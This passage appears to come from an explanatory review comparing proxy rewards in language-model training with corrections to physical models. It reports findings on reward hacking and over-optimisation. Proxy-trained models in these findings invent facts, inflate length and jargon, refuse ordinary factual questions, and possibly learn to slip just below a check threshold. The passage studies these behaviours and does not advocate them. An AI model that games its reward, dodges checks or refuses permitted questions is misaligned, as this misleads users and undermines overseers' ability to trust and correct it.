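The traffic controller's proxy, average speed, has weaker support. The true aim is short journeys, and among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter journeys. This is partly because people don't stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the relation fails when a controller makes a car do that.

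*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown. The definition starts from a base policy, a familiar way of behaving such as an imitation of human drivers. A reward function is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

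The definition sets no condition on states that the base policy never visits, so a learned reward can meet it just by fitting the true reward well on the base policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error there is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

A proxy reward can correlate strongly with true quality and still be highest for the worst output. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), three possible outputs have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If a model produced them 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the time (these frequencies are invented), the correlation between proxy reward and true quality would be 0.94.

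### Limiting how far the policy moves

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies that stay close to the base policy. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r)·[G̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of visits to that pair divided by the base policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The guarantee doesn't apply if the new policy visits a state-action pair that the base policy never visits.

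Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy's values follow a normal distribution under the base policy. The new policy keeps only the best-scoring part of the familiar behaviour.

| Part kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | at least +0.25 |
| Best tenth | 9 | 1.75 | at least −0.06 |
| Best hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | at least −4.13 |

If the proxy and true rewards were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, keeping the 1% of outputs with the highest proxy reward would raise the average true reward by 2.1 standard deviations. With a different joint distribution, the same correlation could allow a large loss, even though the policy produces only outputs that the base policy already produced.

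The resulting remedy is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Standard language-model training instead penalises KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so its choices stay close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The √χ² penalty penalises this drift because it compares the states the policies visit. Small errors built up in the same way in the coupled climate runs. For a language model, the two kinds of penalty coincide because only one sequence of words leads to any given text.

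The table gives median true rewards over five training runs. The first four rows use the simulations from the reward-repair experiments.

| | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
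| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. With the χ² penalty, the policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward for traffic and insulin, but only 11 per cent for the pandemic. Good lockdown rules may lie far from the base policy, and the penalty would then exclude them, as a validity constraint would. The penalised results also use the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer couldn't identify without measuring the true reward.

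The method is safe because it falls back on familiar behaviour. The proxy doesn't have to be right anywhere else, so the method's success is no evidence that a proxy can replace physics outside the data.

### How quality changes under harder optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true reward to compare the proxy reward with. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the usual method, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human labellers and labels the training data for a smaller proxy.

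Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on proxy rewards, with a KL penalty. After 600 steps, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match was between 41 and 66 per cent, depending on the pairing of language model and proxy. In one run, this share rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at the end, while the gold reward stayed flat after step 370. Wang and colleagues attribute this levelling off, rather than a collapse in quality, to the KL penalty.

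Performance did decline in other runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions from outside the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples as its answers gained citations and legal jargon. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero during training, so the proxy may never have met Laidlaw's definition.

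Real users' reactions can produce the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to earn more "Love" reactions. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent under moderate optimisation and 2.8 per cent under aggressive optimisation. Only the aggressively optimised model began to say "bye" repeatedly.

Wang and colleagues also tested best-of-64 selection, which generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. More training comparisons reduced the unmatched share of the gain, from 42 per cent with 5,000 pairs to 17 per cent with 80,000.

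Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much true gain a set of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Designers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. In the theory's simplest case, where every response could answer every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper bound on the gain by only 37 per cent. The dependence on M fitted experiments well over that range, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about responses they don't include. Real reward models do generalise to some extent, which can help or hurt.

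### Judgements instead of measurements

A flow gauge can be wrong, as the Oregon floods may have shown, but human judgements of answers have a source of error that gauges don't, because an answer's tone, length or apparent confidence can sway them. The people who supply labels may also want something different from what the eventual users want, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

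Wang and colleagues found that two proxies trained on pairs from the same pool can lead models to fail in different ways. They built one proxy on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model, and matched their accuracy on held-out pairs at 79.8 per cent. Neither proxy checked facts. Models optimised against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests. Models optimised against the Llama proxy invented such details much less often, but left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this difference, just as offline scores failed to separate good climate corrections from bad ones.

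A reward is in one respect easier to get right than a physical prediction, because a constant error doesn't change which answer the optimiser selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to explain why an imperfect proxy need not cause any decline. Whether it does depends on whether the error is larger for the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### Labels where the optimiser ends up

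Reward models usually train on comparisons between the starting model's answers. People can judge new answers at any time, so a reward correction should be easier to update than a flood model.

Fresh labels help, but only to a limited extent. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that repeatedly collecting preferences and retraining reduces over-optimisation, but the improvement levels off after about three rounds and the problem never disappears. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy with the gold reward on a random share of training answers and penalised any that the proxy had overrated. They set the penalties so that the expected penalty was the same at every checking rate. The trained model's answers beat the starting model's in 66.6 per cent of comparisons without checks, 67.2 per cent when 2 per cent of answers were checked, and 71.4 per cent when 20 per cent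 were checked. Rare checks with large penalties made the training signal erratic.

New labels may also become less reliable as the model improves, whereas improving a climate model doesn't make thermometers less accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checks on language-model answers. In one study, a checker without a reference answer caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

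### More inputs, and a policy that learns

The crystalliser's correction takes two inputs, temperature and composition. With 100 settings for each, there are 10,000 combinations. An answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible forms. Most are gibberish, and a reward model can treat many of the rest alike, but no dataset will surround the answers an optimiser might find. Engineers can often narrow a correction's inputs, as Fey and colleagues did by giving theirs the recent history of one robot joint at a time. A reward correction usually has to take in the whole answer, because the answer's quality depends on all of it.

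Reinforcement learning also changes which answers the model writes, while best-of-n selection only picks among answers the starting model already writes. In one of Wang's pairings, formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the unmatched gain after reinforcement learning, but none of it under best-of-n. In another, reinforcement learning lengthened the starting model's answers from 218 to 847 tokens.

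Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the policy can exploit the proxy reward without intending to. It might also learn to avoid checks. When Wang and colleagues checked only answers above a fixed suspicion threshold, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. The evidence is weak, because the difference from randomly checked runs was 3.6 percentage points and its interval included zero.

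*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective provably ends badly if the system is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting capability by the right amount gives good outcomes. Real systems may or may not meet those conditions. Engineering optimisers also search for high scores, and the humanoid that failed its landing had probably exploited errors in the simulated motors. A proxy reward therefore differs from a physics model in degree, and the difference is largest for models of weather or rivers, where nothing searches for high scores.

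### Physical formulas that behave like proxies

Most physical prior models contain formulas with much weaker support than conservation of mass, so comparing average speed with that law is an unfair test of proxies. The evaporation formula in the Great Lakes study, for example, in effect uses temperature as a proxy for energy because the two are correlated. Under simulated warming that correlation broke down and the formula failed, much as average speed did.

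A model can obey an exact law and still predict wrongly if the law leaves too much undetermined, as the mass-conserving network in the same study showed. The useful distinction is between relations that come from a mechanism still operating in the new conditions and relations that come from circumstances particular to the old ones. Physical models and rewards can contain both.

### Proxies that hold far from the data

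An exact check of the desired result can be as dependable as a conservation law. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task with such a check. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and a language model has to explain which of the request's ten features decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every smallest set of features that settles each decision. They trained the same model on the exact score and on several degraded versions of it, then tested it on rules it hadn't seen. The model's exact score before this training was 0.731.

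| Reward used in training | Reward reported | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Are the deciding features among those cited? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision itself right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third rewards have no penalty for irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite too many. One explanation listed eight features when only three decided the outcome. A reward that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm, which counts against assuming that every learned judge is a bad proxy. Further runs confirmed that the second reward did harm, but not how much.

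Checks used in practice also have gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics seldom accept a wrong answer but reject about 7 to 14 per cent of correct ones. Software tests make the opposite error of accepting wrong answers. On 28.5 per cent of tasks sampled from a standard benchmark, an attacker found a fix that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. A proof checker verifies a proof of the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

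A check's error rate matters less than whether the policy can trigger the errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, randomly reversing the rewards on 40 per cent of questions lowered final accuracy in mathematics only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

A proxy is therefore a reasonable fallback if it checks the wanted result completely, or if its mistakes are mainly rejections of good behaviour. Such rejections lose some improvements but don't push the optimiser towards bad behaviour. A robot's distance from its target can also work if being closer is always better, because geometry doesn't change outside the labelled region. A steep penalty for collisions can be crude and still work, like the repulsive energy that keeps simulated beads apart. Average speed, answer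 length and users' reactions are poor fallbacks, because each is linked to quality through patterns of behaviour that an optimiser can change.

Even when a check is sound, the learned correction added to it must be capped so that it can't override the check. Suppose the check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the correction is limited to between −0.4 and 0.4. A passing answer then scores at least 0.6 and a failing one at most 0.4, however badly the correction extrapolates. With a cap above 0.5, a failing answer could outscore a passing one.

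### Which physics findings should carry over

Results about fitting and testing should apply to rewards with little change. A correction's score on held-out data should poorly predict how it behaves under optimisation. *CriticHack* (2026), on visual rewards for robots, cites earlier evidence that a low prediction error need not mean a small loss after optimisation. Variety in the data should also matter more than quantity. Thousands of comparisons between one policy's answers would offer little variety, like the many readings from the crystalliser's six training batches.

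Switching off the correction in unfamiliar states should work worse for reward models than for climate models. In the climate runs, the coarse model tended to return a column to familiar states once the faulty correction was off. A correlated proxy doesn't have this effect. If unfamiliar behaviour scores highly on the proxy, switching off the correction removes the only thing that might have discouraged it. Expert augmentation should also work worse, because it generates new training cases from the prior model. If that model is average speed, the new cases would label blocking the slip road as good driving.

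Error sizes in physical models and reward models can't be compared. An error of 2 degrees has a fixed meaning, while an error of 2 points of reward depends on an arbitrary scale and may not affect how options are ranked. Recovering a true physical parameter also has no obvious counterpart, because the weight a proxy puts on speed need not correspond to any fixed fact about what people want. Tests on withheld conditions have a similar difficulty. A flood model can eventually be checked against a larger flood, but people asked about a situation nobody has faced may disagree or change their minds, which leaves no settled answer to score the reward against.
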